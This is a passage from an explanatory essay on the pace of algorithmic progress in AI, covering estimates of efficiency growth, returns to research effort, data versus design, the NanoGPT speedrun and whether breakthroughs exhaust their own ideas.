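Threefold a year is a reasonable historical baseline for algorithmic progress in pretraining. For recent progress across the whole training process, 3- to 10-fold a year looks plausible, though the evidence doesn't rule out values well outside that range. As a rough check, Ho compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. That comparison implies progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

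### How much of it is data

If algorithmic efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. One possible explanation, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge gives in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), is that most of the gains forecasters attribute to algorithms come from better training data.

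Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their designs practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that people measure. Llama 2 is probably better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Developers also pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and they commission copies of websites such as Airbnb where AI agents can practise. The labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as Millidge could tell, from the big AI developers.

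Millidge acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence, and he suggests an experiment that would supply some. It would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, to see whether changing the design or the data makes the bigger difference. The curve-fitting studies can't answer this, because a model that needs less text might have better text or might make better use of it. Ho offers some evidence against Millidge, pointing out that several studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Data clearly matters a great deal, but Millidge's claim that it accounts for most of the improvement is still an informed guess.

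If Millidge is right, much of the progress in machine learning comes from data that developers produce. How returns diminish would then depend on the source of the data. Filtering the web resembles mining, since the worst pages go first and each further pass removes less. The millionth expert-written question may cost no more than the first, but a set of chemistry problems mostly improves a model's chemistry, so a developer has to keep placing larger orders to sustain steady percentage gains. This corresponds to β = 1 in the Jones law, even though no single question got harder to write. Synthetic data could replenish itself, since a better model can write better training material for the next one.

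Data also fits the claim about replaceability unusually well, because nobody has to discover a dataset, and a developer that can't get a competitor's can pay for another. Millidge expects the easy gains from data to slow. In 2025 he saw signs that design changes, such as DeepSeek's new attention mechanism and the Muon optimizer, were starting to contribute more.

### Price is a different measure

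AI prices have fallen faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress suggest. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on games and puzzles.

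These prices are for running a finished model, while algorithmic efficiency, as defined here, is about training one. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer that trains a small model for much longer than usual uses more training compute to get a model that is cheaper to run. Prices also fall when chips improve, competition cuts profit margins, distillation produces a smaller model, or investors cover a company's losses.

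*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to remove some of these influences. In their data, the price of achieving a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then kept only open models, whose prices should depend less on profit margins because any company can host them. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with about 3-fold a year for algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with the 3-fold of the 2024 paper and a guess of about 4-fold by Amodei. Their similarity is less reassuring than it looks, because one of the figures is about running models and another is about training them.

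Tracking the price of a single score can also make progress appear to slow when it may not have. When models first reach a given score, the price of achieving it falls 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. The price of any one score would then fall more slowly as the score got older, even if newer scores were becoming cheaper as fast as ever.

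### The trouble with a maximum score

A more common mistake is to infer diminishing returns from slowing gains on a test that models have nearly mastered. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence of diminishing returns and an argument against an intelligence explosion.

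But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so yearly gains can shrink even when the rate of improvement is constant. Suppose a model starts with as many right answers as wrong ones, and the ratio of right to wrong triples every year. Its scores would be 50%, 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%, so the yearly gains would be 25, 15, 6.4 and 2.4 points. The gains could shrink even if progress sped up. If the ratio tripled in the first year, then rose fourfold, fivefold and sixfold in the next three, the gains would be 25, 17.3, 6.1 and 1.4 points.

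The share of remaining errors removed is a more sensible measure, and by that measure the two years look much the same. A gain of 16.1 points from 44%, about GPT-3's score, removes 29% of a model's errors, while a gain of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%.

GPQA scores also flattened as the best models neared the maximum, according to *The Declining Cost of Intelligence* by Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti, which covers 209 models released between 2023 and April 2026. Over much of the same period, the cost of scoring 75% on the hardest version of GPQA fell more than 700-fold. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that AI research was running out of ideas.

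The spending El Louadi reports rose almost fivefold without a matching rise in the share of errors removed each year. That could be a sign of diminishing returns, but the money also pays for chips, and by 2025 leading developers had little reason to spend it on raising MMLU scores. Testing for diminishing returns requires a measure on which scores still have room to rise.

### Has the rate changed?

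*Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the pace of progress had changed by estimating separate rates before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case. The difference was large for 2017 and small for the other years, but the data were too limited to detect a modest change.

The same paper found that algorithms account for a shrinking share of the improvement in language models. They explain about 41% of the gain between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% of the gain between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3. The researchers think a sharp rise in spending on computing is a more likely cause than a shortage of new ideas, because they saw no fall in the rate of algorithmic progress after the Transformer was introduced.

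The best score on the Epoch AI index, which has no fixed maximum, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The index reflects computing power as well as methods, but Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This suggests that better methods and data produced much of the rise. However, METR's long records of algorithmic optimisation show no marked change of pace.

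So there is no good evidence that algorithmic progress has slowed. Its rate has at least held steady, and it probably rose when developers began training models to reason. It is hard to say how much it rose, because the 3-fold and 10-fold estimates cover different things.

These rates of progress alone don't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, because applying the Jones law also requires the growth of research effort, meaning the researchers and computing behind the gains. If effort had doubled every year with no duplication, steady 3-fold annual growth would put β at 0.63 and 10-fold growth would put it at 0.30. With constant effort, β would be zero in both cases.

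## How much research each improvement has cost

On a path of steady growth, the returns to research, r, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues did this calculation for AI in September 2026. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for pretraining, and that research effort triples too. This gives

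r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

where the logarithms (ln) turn yearly multiples into growth rates. An r of 1 means that efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles.

The research required per improvement is research effort divided by efficiency gains, and both numbers are uncertain. Efficiency may be growing 3-fold or 10-fold a year, and research effort is even harder to measure.

### Counting research effort

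The number of researchers is the obvious measure of research effort, and its growth rate depends on who is counted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of a new field tends to grow faster than a broad one because it starts from fewer people. The faster growth gives a lower estimate of r.

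Neither count is clearly right. A company's headcount includes people who do no research and leaves out academics whose published ideas the company uses. A count of the whole sector includes many people whose work never reaches a leading model.

Computing power is a further complication because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. The numbers of staff and chips both grew quickly over the same years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which of them produced the discoveries. If chips contributed, an estimate of r that counts only people will be too high.

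Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting each one's growth by its share of the research budget, because a company that spends its money well should get as much from its last dollar on chips as from its last dollar on salaries. If chips take two-thirds of the budget, then 1% more chips adds about two-thirds of 1% to research effort. Tadepalli applies this method to figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Staff grows 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute grows 3.7-fold, with compute taking two-thirds of the budget, so research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year.

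The table divides two rates of efficiency growth by each of these rates of effort growth.

| What counts as research effort | Yearly growth in effort | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 1.23-fold | about 5 | about 11 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff and experiment compute | 3.2-fold | 0.95 | 2.0 |

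The last row probably comes closest to what a leading company puts into research, but that depends on how large experiments have to be. More chips allow more experiments if researchers can learn what they need from small training runs. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the final training run, the number a company can run may hardly rise, because final runs have been growing about as fast as its supply of chips. Research effort would then have grown much more slowly than 3.2-fold a year, and r would be higher.

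AI systems now also do some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they had no figures for what companies spend on it, so their estimate of 1 describes the period before AI did much of the research.

### Chess, where the simple division fails

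Dividing the growth rates gives the right answer only if both have been steady for long enough. Erdil and colleagues found that this method was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine.

Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured efficiency by converting gains in the engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into the increase in computer speed that would have improved its play as much. A gain of about 100 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency.

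Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the Jones law to all 255 measurements gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The separate estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests therefore made progress only about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency took 1.39 times as much research as the one before, after allowing for duplication.

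With these values, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that. Under the Jones law, that pace can't last, but using simple division means assuming that it will.

Chess provides the best evidence available for software because testing did not rise in step with the engine's strength, which makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately. The standard error on β is only 0.07, and the result is direct evidence that ideas get harder to find in at least this one area of software. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about as much as three independent observations for separating λ from β.

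Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case some progress attributed to the tests would have happened anyway. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

### Other estimates for software and AI

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of limits). They had much less data for these four fields, with a single figure for how quickly efficiency had improved in each, over periods of 4 to 21 years. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

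One figure is not enough to determine λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues began with a very broad assumption, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and used the figure to narrow it. The starting assumption allowed only positive values of β, so these four estimates can be used to judge how quickly ideas get harder to find, but not whether they do.

Some of the figures are also rough. The estimate of 3.5 for SAT solvers is the highest of the four, but it relies on a two-year doubling time that nobody measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a paper whose abstract reported that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

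In 2025 Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, but argued that the debate rests on data and assumptions that are less reliable than most people realise.

Tadepalli's estimate of r, from October 2026, is 1.07. Unlike most of the others, it is meant to measure the efficiency of running trained models rather than training them. It uses a weighted average of four rates of efficiency growth, with half the weight on the fall in the cost of running models and a sixth on each of three estimates based on training. One of those three leaves out every improvement whose benefit depends on scale, and is only about 9% a year. Dropping it and splitting its weight between the other two would raise r to about 1.24.

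Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match either. The staff growth figure covers the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the training estimates go back to 2012. AI companies probably hired more slowly in the earlier years, and if so, the mismatch makes r too low.

Tadepalli also lists estimates of r from the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and Houlden put it at 1.2 for computer vision, and Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 across software fields.

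| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Software fields | | 1 to 4 |
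| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training AI models | 1 | |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

(The ranges from Erdil and colleagues are 90% intervals, except for chess, where Tadepalli worked out a 95% interval from the standard error. Tadepalli's own range is also a 95% interval.)

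Most of the ranges include 1, which would be the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration if AI systems did all the research. For AI, any value of r between about 0.5 and 3 is hard to rule out. Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years. The sixth doubling then takes about 320 researcher-years if r is 3, and about 100,000 if r is 0.5.

The central estimates for AI are closer together than this, but they are not independent. Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. both use the figure for language models from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and Tadepalli and Erdil et al. use the same figure for computer vision. A mistake in either figure would affect several rows of the table.

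Dividing growth rates would give a plausible value for r even if the extra researchers had achieved nothing. In the table, only the chess estimate comes with evidence that more effort sped up progress.

Experiments could supply such evidence for AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what the teams achieve. They recognise that this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

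### The NanoGPT speedrun

Another approach is to follow a single project and count the hours behind each improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model starts out the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The code is public, so each record builds on the one before. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, a few of them with AI agents, and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

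In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records by where the idea came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or a software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply, for a total speed-up of about 31-fold after rounding. That is five doublings, which can be added, unlike the factors. Imported ideas account for about 2.7 of them, adapted ideas for 1.6 and invented ideas for 0.7.

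Inventions became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records, which run to January 2025, was an invention. This was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Of the records since then, 33% were inventions. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and once they had caught up, they had to come up with more of the ideas themselves.

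METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, leaving only a factor of about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. One record cut the time substantially just by switching to FlexAttention, a recently released software library that had taken a lot of work to build, very little of it by the contestant.

Deep ideas kept appearing as the contest went on. Record 58 introduced a new form of attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another) for which METR found no clear precedent. Record 62 combined a 2017 technique with recent work by DeepSeek. The only breakthrough METR mentions, Muon, came early, but METR counts an idea as a breakthrough only if it has been widely adopted, and recent ideas have had little time for that.

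### Sixteen hours for 1%

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human labour had gone into the records. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six took 142 hours in total and produced gains that added up to 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14 hours.

METR then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records in the interviews, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, and a total of roughly 1,650 hours for all the records up to April 2026.

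Each 1% gain leaves 99% of the previous training time, so halving the time takes about 69 gains (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). At 16 hours each, they take about 1,100 hours, or nearly seven months of full-time work for one person. That work costs about $165,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

METR found that the labour needed for a 1% gain had stayed roughly constant since January 2025, while the training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. Under the mining comparison, it should have risen. If β were 1, it would have doubled over this period, from about 11 hours to 22. The constant figure implies that β is close to zero, in which case a team of fixed size could go on halving the training time every 1,100 hours indefinitely. METR doubts that the figure would stay constant over a wider range.

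As with transistors, the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A 1% improvement saved 1.8 seconds when training took three minutes, but only 0.9 seconds once training took half as long, so the seconds saved per hour of work fell by half.

Before about the nineteenth record, a 1% gain cost around $200 of labour, compared with about $2,500 afterwards. The early gains were cheap because other people had already done the research. METR estimates that an invented idea takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one. The first contestants used up a stock of published ideas that nobody had yet applied to this model, and the cost of a gain then settled at roughly the cost of finding new ones. A single curve fitted to the whole contest would show strong depletion because it would combine these two periods.

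### Why the cost may not have risen

The simplest explanation is that depletion was too mild to notice. If β were 0.5, the hours needed for a 1% gain would have risen from about 13 to 19 as the training time halved. Among the six records in the interviews, a 1% gain took anywhere from about 4 hours to more than 50, so a rise of that size could easily go unnoticed. If there is no duplication, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models implies a β of about 0.5, which is consistent with the speedrun. A β of 1 or more is harder to reconcile with the speedrun, because the hours needed would then have at least doubled, which should have been visible.

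The missing hours might have gone into ideas that failed. The contest records only successes, and both contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One spent about 20 of the 25 hours behind record 34 on exploration that mostly produced nothing useful. Record 58 took roughly three days of trying about 30 ideas, one of which worked. Little of this work was visible to the language model in the code. Its estimate for record 46 was about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40.

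This kind of survivorship makes every gain seem to have taken less research than it did, but it would hide depletion only if failures had become more common over time. They may have, since the contributors told METR that fewer ideas remained. But they also said that their tools and intuition had improved, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, ideas did get harder to find, but an hour of work achieved more in 2026 than in early 2025. A count of hours would not show this, just as a count of chip researchers would not show an improvement in their equipment.

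The six interview records don't show research time rising either. The two latest took about 9 and 12 hours per 1%, while the two earliest took 36 and 53. Six records are far too few to establish a trend, and METR chose them to cover different types of improvement.

METR also left out work that didn't belong to any particular record. One contributor estimated that he had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the contest and discussing ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. METR also left out people who tried but never set a record. It is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 produced 90% of the total speed-up, which suggests that there is no large group of unseen contributors, but it is difficult to know how many people gave up.

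Imported ideas could explain why the effort per improvement has stayed constant, even if all these hours were counted correctly. Two-thirds of the records since January 2025 still took or adapted an idea from elsewhere, and three of the six interview records drew on published work. Researchers around the world put far more effort into producing that work than contestants put into applying it. If those researchers put in more effort each year, new ideas could keep arriving at the same rate even as each one became harder to find. The contestants' effort per improvement would then stay flat while the whole field's rose. This is probably the strongest reason not to conclude from the speedrun that β is zero for AI research in general. Any estimate based on a company's own staff undercounts effort in the same way.

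Contributors also moved from one part of the system to another. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's design, later ones mainly from work on attention and on dividing computation between chips, and the most recent more from work on the optimizer and low-level code. This roughly fits the tunnelling version of the mining comparison, in which people move on as each tunnel runs out. The average research needed per improvement could then stay level for a long time, provided there was always another part of the system that nobody had worked on much.

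It is also unclear how well a contest with such a small model represents frontier research. Some tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, although others, such as Muon, carry over. The contest also measures training time rather than the number of calculations, so contestants get credit for using the same chips more fully. In separate analyses, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach found that the number of calculations needed to match GPT-2 has fallen only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019, while the training time has fallen 2.5-fold a year.

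Testing an idea in the speedrun is also unusually cheap. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each record made testing cheaper by shortening the full training run, which now takes half as long as it did in January 2025. Frontier developers have instead moved to ever larger training runs. METR notes that they may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell how well a new pretraining method works, so at that scale the cost of an improvement depends heavily on computing power as well as researchers' time.

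## Whether more compute and new breakthroughs open up further ideas

Bigger training runs make experiments more expensive, but they also change which ideas are useful. An idea that saves nothing on a small run may save most of the cost of a large one, so buying more chips could replenish the stock of useful ideas. Breakthroughs could too, because each one gives researchers something new to improve and to combine with older ideas.

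### Why the small improvements don't add up

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps made little difference, and even the largest gains were under twofold. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate saved less than 5%. A newer activation function (the simple calculation each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold.

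The gains didn't multiply either. Together, four of the changes should have made the model about 3.5 times as efficient as an early Transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed.

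At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, together produced a 7.9-fold gain. They then added published estimates for three things they couldn't test: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network on each piece of text. That brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

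### How an idea gains value with compute

The missing gains could come from ideas that save more as training runs grow. Suppose that with an old method each step up in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, so the steps take 10, 100, 1,000 units and so on. With a new method each step takes only five times as much as the last, but the first takes 50 units. At the third step the new method is still slightly worse, at 1,250 units against 1,000. At the fourth step the old method needs 1.6 times as much compute as the new one, at the eighth 26 times and at the twelfth 410 times. A researcher with only enough compute for three steps would have rejected the new method.

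Gundlach and colleagues found a gap of this kind between the LSTM and the Transformer. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and tracked the excess loss, the part of the loss that better training could still remove. This scaled with training compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

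In the small experiments, the LSTM needed about 10^16 calculations to reach a loss that the Transformer reached with an eighth as many. A millionfold increase in compute, to 10^22 calculations, multiplies that saving by about 47, to more than 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give 352-fold for the compute used in a typical large training run in 2023.

The other change whose benefit grows with compute is the switch from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing a budget between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Chinchilla's formula for loss is correct and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule would waste. Their formula gives these savings:

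| Compute used under the Kaplan rule (calculations) | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | almost none |
| 10^20 | 1.2-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^24 | 18-fold |

An experiment at 10^19 would not have revealed this idea.

With both changes included, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The Transformer accounts for 8.5 of them, the Chinchilla rule for 1.9, and all the improvements that save the same fraction at every scale for 1.4. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small unlisted inventions could explain the gap.

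These totals extrapolate from compute budgets of around 10^16 to ones about a million times larger. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolation implies. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every calculation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

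Their share may even be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a constant twofold gain, probably also save more at larger scales. It cites one estimate of a 7-fold saving at 10^22 calculations and another of a 20-fold saving at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

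### Measured progress without new ideas

A scale-dependent idea can make research look productive when nobody is discovering anything. In the example with steps, a developer could adopt the new method at the fourth step and then do nothing but buy more computers until the twelfth. Its efficiency gain over the old method would still rise from 1.6-fold to 410-fold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever larger compute budgets. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A developer who already uses Transformers would therefore gain only the twofold advantage.

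This complicates the estimates of r, because the Jones law treats every rise in efficiency as a result of research. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues as finding that efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, those rates imply an r of 0.37 and 0.83. The lower value understates the returns to research, because researchers were mainly looking for ideas that would help large models. But the higher value includes gains that required growing compute, so it would be too optimistic for a developer whose compute had stopped growing.

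A separate experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a test close to the one Millidge had proposed. They trained models using combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a scale of 10^19 calculations, better data had given a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year.

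So Millidge appears to be right about small models, at least on those benchmarks. Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large ones. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Research on model design has also made larger training runs possible, a benefit their test can't measure. Many inventions stop large runs from failing, for instance by controlling the size of each update. These save almost no compute on a run that would have succeeded anyway, but without them a larger compute budget would be unusable.

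More compute can also make ideas less useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han, who compared datasets that were mostly selections from the same web crawl, call this kind of progress "consumption of a finite stock". If filtering also loses its value at scale, a developer could stop gaining from it before the stock runs out.

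### Ideas that wait for bigger computers

Larger compute budgets replenish the supply of ideas only if they make undiscovered ideas worth finding or easier to find. Increasing the value of a known idea doesn't add to the supply. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown, but developers adopted the Transformer years ago, so this growth gives them nothing further to discover.

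Forethought describes algorithmic ideas as a series of pools that open as compute budgets grow. Ideas in a newly opened pool should be easier to recognise, because their larger efficiency gains stand out more clearly against a well-tuned older method. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, a clumsy version built with 2026 budgets might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but nobody would have missed it. The longer a scale-dependent idea goes undiscovered, the more valuable it becomes and the harder it is to overlook, which strengthens the case for replaceability.

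The Chinchilla rule fits this description well, and using trial and error to train models to reason may be another example. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, so Forethought suspects that the method works poorly or not at all on models below a certain size. It acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence for this and that nobody has measured how the saving changes with compute.

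Researchers are still finding scale-dependent ideas. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers that start with fewer layers and gain more partway through training. Compared with a standard Transformer, this reduced the compute needed 1.55-fold at 10^20 calculations and 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21. They project a 2.7-fold reduction at 10^25.

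This effect is much weaker than that of moving from the LSTM to the Transformer. Chen and colleagues project that the saving grows by about 12% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 90% for the Transformer. They also note that ideas with a constant benefit are more common. The Muon optimizer, for example, gives a gain of about 1.4-fold at every scale. Scale-dependent ideas seem to be rare, and one has a far larger effect than the rest, so it is hard to predict from past ideas when the next big one will appear or whether larger budgets will reveal it.

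*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests comparing how much model capabilities have improved at each of several fixed training budgets. If recent ideas are scale-dependent, the improvement should be larger at larger budgets. The comparison requires good models trained at very different scales and has not yet been done.

### Does each breakthrough exhaust its own ideas?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on the image classifier AlexNet, thinks the field needs new ideas again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. How easily researchers find those ideas may depend on what earlier breakthroughs left to discover.

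Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, using 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. An idea becomes active when its noun is first stable and inactive after three years without being stable, though it can become active again later.

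The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, but declined after each jump. Lu and colleagues described the number of active ideas with a model from ecology in which a population grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, which is evidence that breakthroughs replenish the supply of ideas. But the number of active ideas later fell below the ceiling rather than levelling off there. Lu and colleagues modelled this fall by multiplying the S-curve by a factor that shrinks exponentially after a certain year. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. The number appears to have started falling again during the current expansion of large language models, before reaching the new ceiling.

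*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes the same S-shaped rise for new methods in general, where gains shrink as people use up a method's opportunities until a new way of working starts another rise. Lu and colleagues explain the decline differently and think the difficulty lies partly with the researchers. They argue that a breakthrough draws people towards it and other lines of work lose support, so even a large number of researchers may explore few directions. The field then loses the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would have come from.

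Their evidence for this crowding includes the Gini coefficient of keyword use, which is 0 when all keywords are used equally and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all the use. It stayed flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. Researchers switched between AI, computer systems and theory roughly 919,000 times, and 54% of those switches were into AI, most often by people in mid-career.

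If crowding is the problem, spreading researchers out should help. Suppose 10,000 people work in one area and λ is 0.5, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of their number and equals 100. If they split evenly between ten equally promising areas, each area has a rate of about 32, for a total of 316. The same people would discover about three times as much, with no change in how hard any idea is to find. But if the other nine areas had nothing to find, the split would cut the rate from 100 to 32.

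*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the focus on large language models narrows the search and may leave the field at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a very different design would be better. That is possible, but so far no measurement supports it.

### Whether nouns measure ideas

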